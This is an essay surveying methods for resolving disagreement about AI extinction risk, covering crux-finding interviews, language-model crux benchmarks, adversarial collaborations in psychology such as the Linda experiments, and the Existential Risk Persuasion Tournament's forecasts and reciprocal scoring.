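Forecasting researchers have put much more work into finding accurate forecasters than questions worth forecasting. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find better questions about AI risk by interviewing 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023. The interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise this probability a lot, usually at three successive dates. Each interviewee could earn $1,000 if one of their events led to one of the most valuable questions. Even so, many leaned toward dramatic events that were unlikely to happen.

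The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to check later. One is about AI systems taking over decisions that governments and banks normally make. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or impose one of several similar restrictions.

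Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used these quick ratings, along with ratings from colleagues who stood in for concerned experts, to select a few questions for more careful forecasts, which took about 20 minutes each. It later added two more questions. In total, the superforecasters rated 13 of the team's questions and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

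Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and forecasters, this difference could more easily be luck (p = .10).

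The comparison favors the interview questions, because the team picked most of them for their high ratings but picked the platform questions for their popularity, which may only show that people care about the answers for their own sake. The team also included two interview questions chosen at random from the bottom half of its list. The superforecasters gave these 0.26% and 0.02% of the maximum VOI, both below the top platform question's 0.28%. So the interview questions' advantage may come as much from the filtering as from the interviews, and filtering a few hundred platform questions the same way might close part of the gap.

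Even the best question scored only 6.34% of the maximum. It concerns whether, by 2050, AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts will then find that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again. A single superforecaster with a strong opinion accounts for much of that score.

The question about frozen assets and blocked voters came second, at 3.55%, but much of its score also came from one person. That superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which is 25% of the maximum. The other seven must have averaged only about half a percent, which is still higher than any of the platform questions scored but far below 3.55%.

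A separate group of 11 concerned experts, whose average forecast of extinction was about 17%, rated random subsets of the questions. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.71% among the six who rated it, was whether the world will still lack an "aligned" general AI in 2070. Such an AI would be broadly capable and pass tests of whether it acts as people intend. A yes would raise these experts' forecasts of extinction by about half and lower the superforecasters' by about a fifth, possibly because the superforecasters would take it to mean that nobody had built any general AI. Both groups would find a yes informative, but it would widen the gap between their forecasts.

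McCaslin and colleagues also tried to address Lewis's problem of many reasons working together. They took four of the superforecasters' best questions and asked for a forecast of extinction under each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. If all four warning signs appeared, the average forecast would rise 10.7-fold. If none appeared, it would fall to about a third of its current level. The group's average was 0.94% by then, so the worst combination would bring it to about 10%, which would still leave the skeptics less worried than the experts were at the start.

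The average had been 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two of the seven superforecasters who answered both surveys roughly quadrupled their forecasts over about seven months, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been reacting to events in AI or to thinking through the combinations. If such forecasts can quadruple in a few months, a VOI calculated from them to two decimal places deserves little trust. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings of individual questions, and none of the differences between the 13 were statistically significant. The superforecasters had just spent weeks discussing AI risk with concerned experts, so others might have rated the questions differently.

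### Whether language models can find cruxes

More than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions take a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of it. The basketball experiment by Reber and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. For each game, they pooled up to 25 cruxes that the model had predicted with up to 25 that its forecasts revealed, then grouped those that the same evidence would settle. Only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

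Shuffling treats the two lists as interchangeable, so a result below the shuffled one means that the lists cover different ground, not that the model was avoiding the right answers. The overlap stayed at about 17% when the researchers asked the model for more specific predictions, which suggests that the original predictions weren't simply too vague to match anything. They found a similar gap for 15 events on Metaculus (39.9% against 70.9%), although there the forecasts drew on web searches that the model naming the cruxes hadn't seen.

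Most of the models naming the cruxes were small. The comparison also counts every question equally, so a model loses as much for missing a trivial crux as for missing the most important one. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the gap remains when each question is weighted by its value of information (VOI).

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores cruxes by VOI, measured from what people did rather than what they expected to do. The researchers chose 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Eight language models each received up to ten news articles about a question and proposed a crux that would resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model looked up whether and when the crux had resolved. The researchers then calculated the KL divergence between the average market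 price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after.

A single price movement isn't enough to measure a crux's VOI, because nobody can see how the price would have moved if the crux had resolved the other way. But if prices are sound probabilities and the movements come from the cruxes, the average divergence over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the average VOI. The researchers therefore score models rather than individual cruxes. A crux that never clearly resolves counts as zero, so vague cruxes don't raise a model's score.

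The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged a divergence of 0.016 bits, equivalent to a price moving from 50% to about 57%. A moment picked at random averaged 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the moment of the largest price change with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%. No model could reach this, since some of the largest changes came from surprises or noise.

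Only two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did significantly better than random timing, and the researchers didn't correct for having run eight significance tests. But more capable models tended to score higher. Knowing how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had turned out also helped three other models forecast the original questions, lowering their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176. The researchers couldn't fairly test newer models on these questions, because the outcomes might have been in those models' training data.

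Small differences in wording had large effects. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed asking whether they would arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on October 25, and the price moved by 0.135 bits. When prosecutors filed charges four days later, the price already reflected most of the news, so the second crux earned 0.002 bits. People in a double crux conversation might have treated the two questions as the same crux.

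Market prices can't easily show which cruxes matter for AI extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. FRI's scores therefore depend on forecasters' own estimates of how much they would change their forecasts, and those estimates may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to the forecasters as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their forecasts by as much as they said they would.

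## Adversarial collaboration in science: the procedure and its record

FRI's forecasters recorded how much various events would change their forecasts, but nobody can check most of those claims until 2030 or later. Psychologists who take part in adversarial collaborations make similar commitments, but about experiments that take months rather than decades. Enough of these projects have finished to give some idea of what people do when the result goes against them.

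### A dispute about setting goals

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez each ran experiments on whether people try harder to reach a goal they helped set. Erez found that they do, while Latham found that helping to set the goal makes little difference. They then ran four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, instead of criticizing each other in print, and published the experiments in 1988.

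According to an account published by SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, Latham and Erez went through each other's studies and then, with Locke present, looked for differences in method that might explain the conflicting results. Some of these differences had never been published. Latham's experimenter thanked participants for taking part and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's participants were told only what score to reach and how many minutes they had. Erez's participants had also discussed their goals in groups of five or six, and they lived in Israel, which is more collectivist than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

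The instructions mattered most. When the experimenter explained an assigned goal in Latham's way, it worked as well as a goal people had helped set. Group discussion and culture made little or no difference, and several other details affected how committed people were but not how well they performed. The three psychologists reported their own mistakes in running the experiments. Each also added a separate comment, since they still disagreed on some points.

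Latham and Erez's collaboration went about as well as an adversarial collaboration can. It helped that they were trying to explain why two laboratories had got different results, because both sets of results could be right and neither researcher had to give up a finding. It's harder to see how someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and someone who thinks it almost certainly won't could both be right.

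### Kahneman's protocol

Kahneman didn't know about this project when he developed his own version of the method, and his first experience of working with an adversary had been less encouraging. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He would design an experiment that he believed her theory couldn't explain, and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict it. The result would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory.

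Eventually she designed a test of his theory that he accepted as fair. He lost, and did the same thing. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become that much cleverer when they see a result they don't like.

Kahneman thinks that people in this situation are sincere both times. Before the experiment, a theorist can defend the theory only by thinking of an extra assumption that reconciles it with a result nobody has seen yet. This is hard, and the theorist doesn't expect the result, so it's easier to concede that it would be a problem. Once the result is known, it's much easier to work backward to the missing assumption.

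Naming a crux involves the same kind of concession. Someone who says "I would change my mind if this turned out to be false" may mean it and still find a reason not to when it does. Kahneman and Treisman agreed on their tests, trusted each other and saw the results almost at once, but neither changed their mind.

Kahneman's next attempt at adversarial collaboration went better. He had claimed that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they hadn't done. Kahneman replied that this regret is wistful and not very intense, so the three of them tested this together. They found that delayed regret was mostly wistful but could also be intense, so neither side had been entirely right.

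*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) set out the full protocol and introduced adversarial collaboration as a new method. It came out of a much harder collaboration. Kahneman recalled that he and Hertwig both really wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other. After the paper came out, Locke wrote to point out that he, Latham and Erez had done something similar 13 years earlier. In an *Erratum* (2001) four months after the paper, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman apologized for having missed that work.

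Under the protocol, a researcher who is tempted to write a critique of someone else's work proposes a joint study instead. If the two sides have very different theories or experimental methods, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. The arbiter coordinates the project, settles disagreements about procedure and collects the data.

The two sides then agree on the details of an initial study. Each tries to identify results that would change their mind "at least to some extent" and says how they would interpret a result that went against their theory. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later. If one side doubts the other's unpublished data, the initial study also repeats the experiment that produced the data.

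The participants accept from the start that the initial study won't settle the matter. Whoever dislikes the result will think of an explanation, so each side may propose one further experiment. Such explanations are easy to invent after the fact, but they become useful if their inventor has to derive a new prediction and test it. Limiting each side to one experiment also ensures that the project ends.

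Finally, both sides and the arbiter publish one article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions on which everyone agrees. If important disagreements remain, each side adds its own discussion, within a length set by the arbiter. The arbiter also controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating, as long as the article explains what happened. Without this rule, a participant who was losing could block publication by refusing to sign. The participants work to deadlines, because delay causes discord, and the arbiter has the casting vote on the choice of journal.

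Participants in an adversarial collaboration don't have to agree at the end. They also don't need a crux in CFAR's sense, because a result that would change someone's mind a little is enough. The procedure therefore avoids most of Lewis's objection that few beliefs depend on a single claim.

### The Linda experiments

Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about one of the best-known findings in psychology. In 1983 Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

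Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

Critics replied that people do better with counts than with probabilities. When Hertwig and his colleague Gerd Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, the effect disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky objected that anyone who sees both questions can spot the trick. They asked each question to a different group, compared the average answers, and found the effect again.

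Hertwig thought the word "and" caused the effect. "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. If people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, they were right to give a higher number. In Munich, he asked groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". The effect disappeared with "who are", which is hard to misread. Almost a third of the students who saw "and" had asked the experimenter what it meant.

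The collaboration started here. Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled anyone in his study. He also thought "who are" gave participants too strong a hint. Hertwig suggested a compromise, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is clumsy but hard to misread.

Hertwig predicted that "and are" would eliminate the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Both expected no effect with "who are". Kahneman also predicted an effect with "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and" to misunderstand.

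Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data from American students. In the first experiment, each group of about 108 students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. They did the same for James, a rebellious son of artists who might be an artist, a Republican or both. They also estimated how many fitted an unrelated filler description, such as "high school teachers". The two follow-up experiments changed the fillers.

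| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: both, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: both, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Linda: both, with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: both, with "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: both, with "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
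| James: both, with "who are" | 26.5 | 24.0 | – |

For Linda, the initial study mostly favored Kahneman. "And are" produced as large an effect as "and", and "feminist bank tellers" produced one too, at 32.3. But "who are" also produced an effect, though both men had expected that wording to eliminate it. For James, no wording produced a statistically significant effect, not even the plain "and". The collaborators suspected that the fillers had contributed to this result.

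Hertwig used his extra experiment to remove the filler items. With about 96 students per group, the effect persisted with "and" but vanished with "and are" and "who are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman added more fillers in his experiment. About 40 students per group ranked the target description among five fillers before giving their estimates, and the effect reappeared with both "and" and "and are", for James as well as Linda.

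So each man's own experiment supported his view. If they had worked separately, each could have published a confirmation of that view, and someone reading both papers would not have known why they conflicted.

They still read the results differently. Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are". He took this to mean that a researcher can make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the right fillers. The comparison is imperfect because the students came from different universities. He agreed that with fillers, ambiguity mattered less than he had thought, but he considered it too early to rule it out.

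Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" in the experiments with fillers, where the clear wording and the ambiguous one gave the same results. He admitted that the experiment without fillers had completely surprised him. He argued that students who see only one description read it carefully and notice that "and are" restricts it, whereas comparing several descriptions encourages them to judge by resemblance. He proposed testing this by distracting students while they answered, which he expected to bring the effect back.

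This looks to me like a larger concession than Kahneman made it sound. If careful readers notice a restriction in "and are" that they don't notice in "and", then "and" is less clear, which was Hertwig's point. Both men also agreed that fillers, which neither had set out to study, lead people to compare descriptions, and that comparing makes the effect more likely.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" on 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. For Linda, they found the effect again and no support for ambiguity as its cause, which favors Kahneman on the original question. For James, they found no effect, which remains a problem for Kahneman because he had expected the effect to occur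 unless something blocked it.

The 2001 paper does not identify a winner, but it includes each side's prediction next to the result. Nobody at the Munk Debate offered the audience anything similar.

### Later collaborations

More recent projects have used larger samples. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), psychologists from three camps tested whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals. One camp said they are, another said both sides are about equally rigid, and the third said rigidity is found mainly at the extremes.

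They first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 measures that researchers had used and removed every measure that any of them considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then asked 2,012 people to rate possible test statements so they could choose a set that didn't favor either side. For example, some participants would read that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others that state economies do better under Republican governors.

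In the main studies, 6,181 Americans rated how accurate such statements were on a scale from 0 to 100, read about research supporting them, and rated them again. Liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points in one study and 14.7 in the other, and conservatives by 17.7 and 12.8. People at the political extremes also moved slightly less than moderates. A typical difference in conservatism or political extremity corresponded to only about a one-point difference in how far people moved.

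All the researchers accept these numbers, but they disagree about which theory won. Someone who believes conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference had the predicted direction in both studies, and someone who believes the two sides are alike can reply that it is close to zero.

The researchers might have avoided this argument by agreeing, before collecting the data, on how large a difference would count. They chose not to, partly because earlier work offered no obvious benchmark. But Kahneman's protocol asks people to say beforehand how they would interpret an unwelcome result, which should prevent this kind of argument. Requiring unanimity about the measure also had a drawback, because anyone whose theory was about one of the other 43 measures can say that nobody tested it.

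Even so, the joint conclusion is useful to an outsider. Whatever the camps think of their theories, they agree that the effects Bowes and colleagues found are too small to matter much in practice. Some researchers had earlier reported much larger differences, so a reader who knew only that literature would probably have expected larger effects.

The collaboration on money and happiness ended in fuller agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising, with each doubling of income bringing roughly the same gain. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalyzed Killingsworth's data to find out why the two findings differed.

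*Income and emotional well-being*, the joint reanalysis, confirmed that happiness levels off as income rises, but only among the least happy 20% of people. Their happiness stops rising at about $100,000, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. Happiness rises steadily with income for people in the middle of the happiness range, and for the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000. These bends partly cancel out when everyone is averaged together, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

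Each of the original studies contained a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton's measure couldn't distinguish between degrees of happiness, because too many people scored near the top, so it mainly detected unhappiness. Killingsworth had assumed that one pattern fitted everybody. Killingsworth and colleagues noted that both mistakes came from standard practices in social science.

This is the most satisfying result of the three, but the procedure was looser than the one Kahneman published in 2001. Killingsworth analyzed the data himself, whereas the protocol puts the arbiter in charge of the data. Deaton, the third person in the conflict, didn't take part, and a note on the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses its conclusions. The subtitle, "A conflict resolved", therefore applies only to Kahneman and Killingsworth.

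*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, describes a collaboration in which AI did some of the preparation. The two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures, and specifically whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

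Language models extracted and organized the competing claims from the debate, which helped the researchers identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments to test the claims. The human collaborators refined these drafts into two preregistered experiments, varying the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and did so even more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

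Mellers, Yuan and colleagues didn't run the same project without AI, so they can't tell whether it helped. Listing claims that other people have published is also easier than predicting one's own cruxes, which language models did badly in the basketball experiment. If models can list published claims well, they could save a lot of work in the dispute over AI risk, where the two sides have written far more than most people could read. The researchers also hoped that both camps would see an AI tool as impartial, which may be harder when the camps disagree about whether to trust AI.

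### What the participants say

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 researchers who had taken part in 18 of these projects. Twenty-nine researchers from 13 projects replied, including three who had been arbiters.

Most respondents said that an adversarial collaboration was harder than an ordinary project, mainly because both sides had to agree on every choice of method before they started. Some thought this saved trouble later, since neither side could complain about a design it had approved. Serious conflict was rare, and the most common answer was that there had been none. Arbiters may have helped prevent it. They described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads, and one analyzed the data without knowing which participants were in which group.

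A majority rated the work as better than their other research, and nobody rated it as worse. Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would do it again, although nine of these would want the right partner or question.

These answers are encouraging, but everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, and people who had abandoned a project might have answered less favourably. Isch and colleagues knew of one collaboration that had broken down, after which the two sides published separately, and there are probably others known only to the people involved. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey, have also campaigned for wider use of the method, though they are frank about these limits.

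About a third of respondents said that they or their adversary had changed their views, a quarter said that neither had, and the rest said it was complicated. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". No respondent said that the results had favored the other side, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed their views enough.

If the results had favored each side about equally often, some of these 29 people should have lost. Perhaps the losers didn't reply, or perhaps these projects rarely produce a loser, as the arbiters thought. One arbiter said both sides tend to have exaggerated beforehand. But we would also see this pattern if the losers had used the 15 extra IQ points to explain away their defeats, and we can't distinguish these explanations from a survey that relies on participants' own accounts.

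### Why bother, if nobody changes their mind?

This would not have surprised Kahneman, who said in his lecture that "People don't change their minds", at least not about anything that matters, and included himself. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he had relied on studies of behavioral priming, such as one in which thinking about old age made people walk more slowly. When other researchers failed to reproduce many of these findings, he publicly retracted the chapter. He then looked for an important opinion he had changed as a result and couldn't find one.

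Kahneman concluded that people accept reasons because they already believe the conclusion, rather than the other way round. Lewis's account of beliefs that rest on many considerations offers a kinder explanation. Kahneman had decades of other evidence for his view of the mind, so losing the evidence from one chapter perhaps shouldn't have changed it much. Observers would find it very hard to distinguish a person with many good reasons from a person who would believe the same thing with none.

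Kahneman still thought adversarial collaboration was worth the trouble, partly for a personal reason. He hated what he called "angry science", in which critics caricature a theory, refute its weakest argument and declare victory. In a 2003 essay quoted in American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*, he complained that "hardly anyone ever admits an error" in these exchanges. After adversarial collaborations, by contrast, he and his adversaries were generally on friendlier terms than when they started.

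His other reason matters more to an outsider than friendlier relations between professors. He believed that researchers bias their results before they collect any data, by choosing experiments they feel are likely to support their views. An adversary pushes for the experiments most likely to prove them wrong. In all three of his experimental collaborations, the results were messy and both sides had made wrong predictions. This disappointed him at first, but he later came to think it was the best outcome available, because each side exposed weaknesses that the other would never have looked for.

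The Linda experiments support him, since each man got the result he wanted from the experiment he chose. Some participants in the survey by Isch and colleagues also support him, saying the experience had made them more skeptical of behavioral science in general. They had seen how easily a researcher can design an experiment to reach a particular conclusion. On this view, the benefit goes to the readers and younger researchers who haven't yet taken a side.

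### What carries over to AI risk

Wikipedia's *Adversarial collaboration* summarizes Tetlock's view that the method should be most useful in a "murky middle", where the conditions for testing theories are poor but not hopeless. He expects it to be hardest to use where researchers disagree about methods, have only second-best ways to test causes, and have split into hostile camps with political allies. Those conditions roughly describe the dispute over AI risk, where nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will cause human extinction.

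Some parts of the dispute can be tested, however. Tegmark and LeCun disagreed about whether engineers can keep AI safe by improving it step by step. Researchers from both sides could agree on a safety technique, predict how well it will work on a more capable model, and then test it together. The result wouldn't show what happens with a superhuman system, but under the protocol, a defender of either view would have to raise that objection before seeing the result.

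Kahneman also completed two collaborations that did not involve an experiment. In one, former friends had published an aggressive comment on his work, and he had written a snide reply. The day before the reply was due, he proposed replacing the exchange with a joint article. They began with what they agreed on, then set out their conflicting views topic by topic. He thought the outcome was vastly better for everyone. People who disagree about AI could do the same in a few weeks.

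The other was with Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of experts, which Kahneman distrusted. They asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust, rather than who was right, and after six or seven years they agreed on three conditions. Each had to overcome objections from his own camp to collaborating at all. The work didn't change either man's general attitude toward experts.

The corresponding question for AI is under what conditions an advanced system would be dangerous. This seems a better question than whether AI is an existential threat, and two people could agree on the answer while disagreeing about how likely those conditions are. But Klein and Kahneman could draw on many cases in which experts had been right or wrong. No system is yet far more capable than people in every field, so neither side can use such a case to correct the other.

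The advance predictions carry over best. In a conditional forecast, a person states before seeing a result how they would interpret it. Giving a number leaves less room for argument than promising to change one's mind "to some extent". If the rigidity researchers had each written down how they would interpret a difference of one point, they would have had less to argue about afterwards.

The extra experiment for each side is much harder to replace. Suppose a skeptic and a concerned expert agree on a warning sign that should appear by 2030, and it doesn't. The concerned expert may say, perhaps correctly, that it has only been delayed. Hertwig and Kahneman could test such explanations with another few hundred students. On AI risk, the next test might take another five years, so the two would need to list the likely excuses in advance and agree on which to accept. When FRI brought skeptics and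 concerned experts together in 2023, it used forecasts instead of experiments, and most of them were still years from being resolved when the project ended.

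## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2023 project grew out of the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI's researchers ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast the dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI, and the rest were superforecasters.

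The experts knew the subjects, while the superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions on other topics, mostly short-range questions in politics and economics. After months of argument, the two groups' estimates were still far apart. If they had agreed on a number, an outsider would have had a good reason to adopt it.

### How the tournament worked

The researchers' call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed questions over periods of less than three years, about ten years, and thirty years or more. Teams would also write explanations of their forecasts to persuade others to change their views, preferably to more accurate ones.

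The tournament ran in stages, and participants worked in teams before the superforecasters and experts began arguing with each other, mainly in written comments. One participant recalled that it took months to reach that point, and that by then the organizers no longer required anyone to post in the discussions.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the results in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) and quoted a long account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey counted 59 questions. The organizers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged him to look at more.

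Participants could earn money for arguments that persuaded others, for correct forecasts of events that might come before a disaster, such as a small pandemic, and for correctly guessing other people's forecasts, but not for correct forecasts about extinction itself.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

The payments for guessing other people's forecasts used a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes its basic form. The organizers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other team's median forecast. Forecasts about engineered pandemics over the next 25 years, for example, can't be scored until the 25 years are up, but the organizers can score each team's prediction of the other's median within days.

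The teams can't confer, so each has to guess what the other will say. If each expects the other to work hard on the question, the natural guess is the best estimate of the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), Alexander calls this a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to scoring against the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

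But the teams could also settle on a Schelling point other than the truth. If each team expects the other to say 1%, both can say 1% and get a perfect score, whether the real risk is 0.01% or 50%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose ground rules that would make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, but these rules can't do much about an honest mistake that both teams share.

A forecaster can also lower her score by using knowledge that others lack. Suppose she has good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. Her best answer is then 1%, whatever she knows about the risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend asking forecasters for both their own forecast and their prediction of the other team's. She can then say 10% without a penalty, but she can't be rewarded for it until the outcome is known.

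A forecaster's prediction of the other team's answer is still useful in a dispute between two camps, because someone who badly misunderstands her opponents will probably predict their forecasts poorly. Reciprocal scoring may be better as a test of that understanding than as a substitute for an outcome that nobody will see for decades.

### Where the two groups ended up

The tournament asked about two levels of disaster. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Even the Black Death would not count as a catastrophe, because its deaths were spread over decades.

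| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures for all causes come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the figures for AI. At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI alone, which looks like a slip, since those are the totals for all causes.

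The experts' forecasts were about twice as high as the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, six times as high for extinction and eight times as high for extinction caused by AI. Alexander's calculations imply that the superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at about 2%. They apparently thought AI was much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill nearly everyone.

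The two groups mostly agreed where the past was a good guide. They gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. As Alexander points out, they disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence" during the tournament, although the participants exchanged millions of words. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't.

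The eightfold gap matters less for policy than its size suggests. Both groups made AI a priority for additional resources, and the superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, so someone who accepts the lower figure could still want governments to do a lot about AI.

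Both groups thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, would probably arrive by 2100, so the superforecasters' lower forecasts of extinction didn't simply come from expecting AI to stall. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median forecast of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure.

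Much of the disagreement must therefore have been about what AGI would do once it existed. Yet the tournament had no question on whether or when AI would become far more capable than people. McCluskey would have preferred to spend his time on how suddenly that might happen, and on when an AGI with the wrong goals would become dangerous. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. Sabien would have recognized these as possible cruxes, but participants with 15 or more other questions to answer had little time to look for them.

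### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the participants may have failed to converge because they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, rather than weighing the evidence carefully. They may have done this more freely on questions where no outcome could embarrass them for decades.

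Two findings fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

Neither finding is strong evidence of bias. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems more capable than people, but doesn't expect such systems for a decade or two, should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to excuse, because it suggests that the most worried participants still misjudged what other people believed after four months of discussion, though they may still have been right about AI.

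Karger also says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that forecasters who gave one risk a higher probability tended to give higher probabilities to others too. That could reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI wouldn't change.

Participants had more mundane explanations. The tournament lasted months, and several of them got tired of it. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls. Another wondered whether strong team loyalty had made people stubborn.

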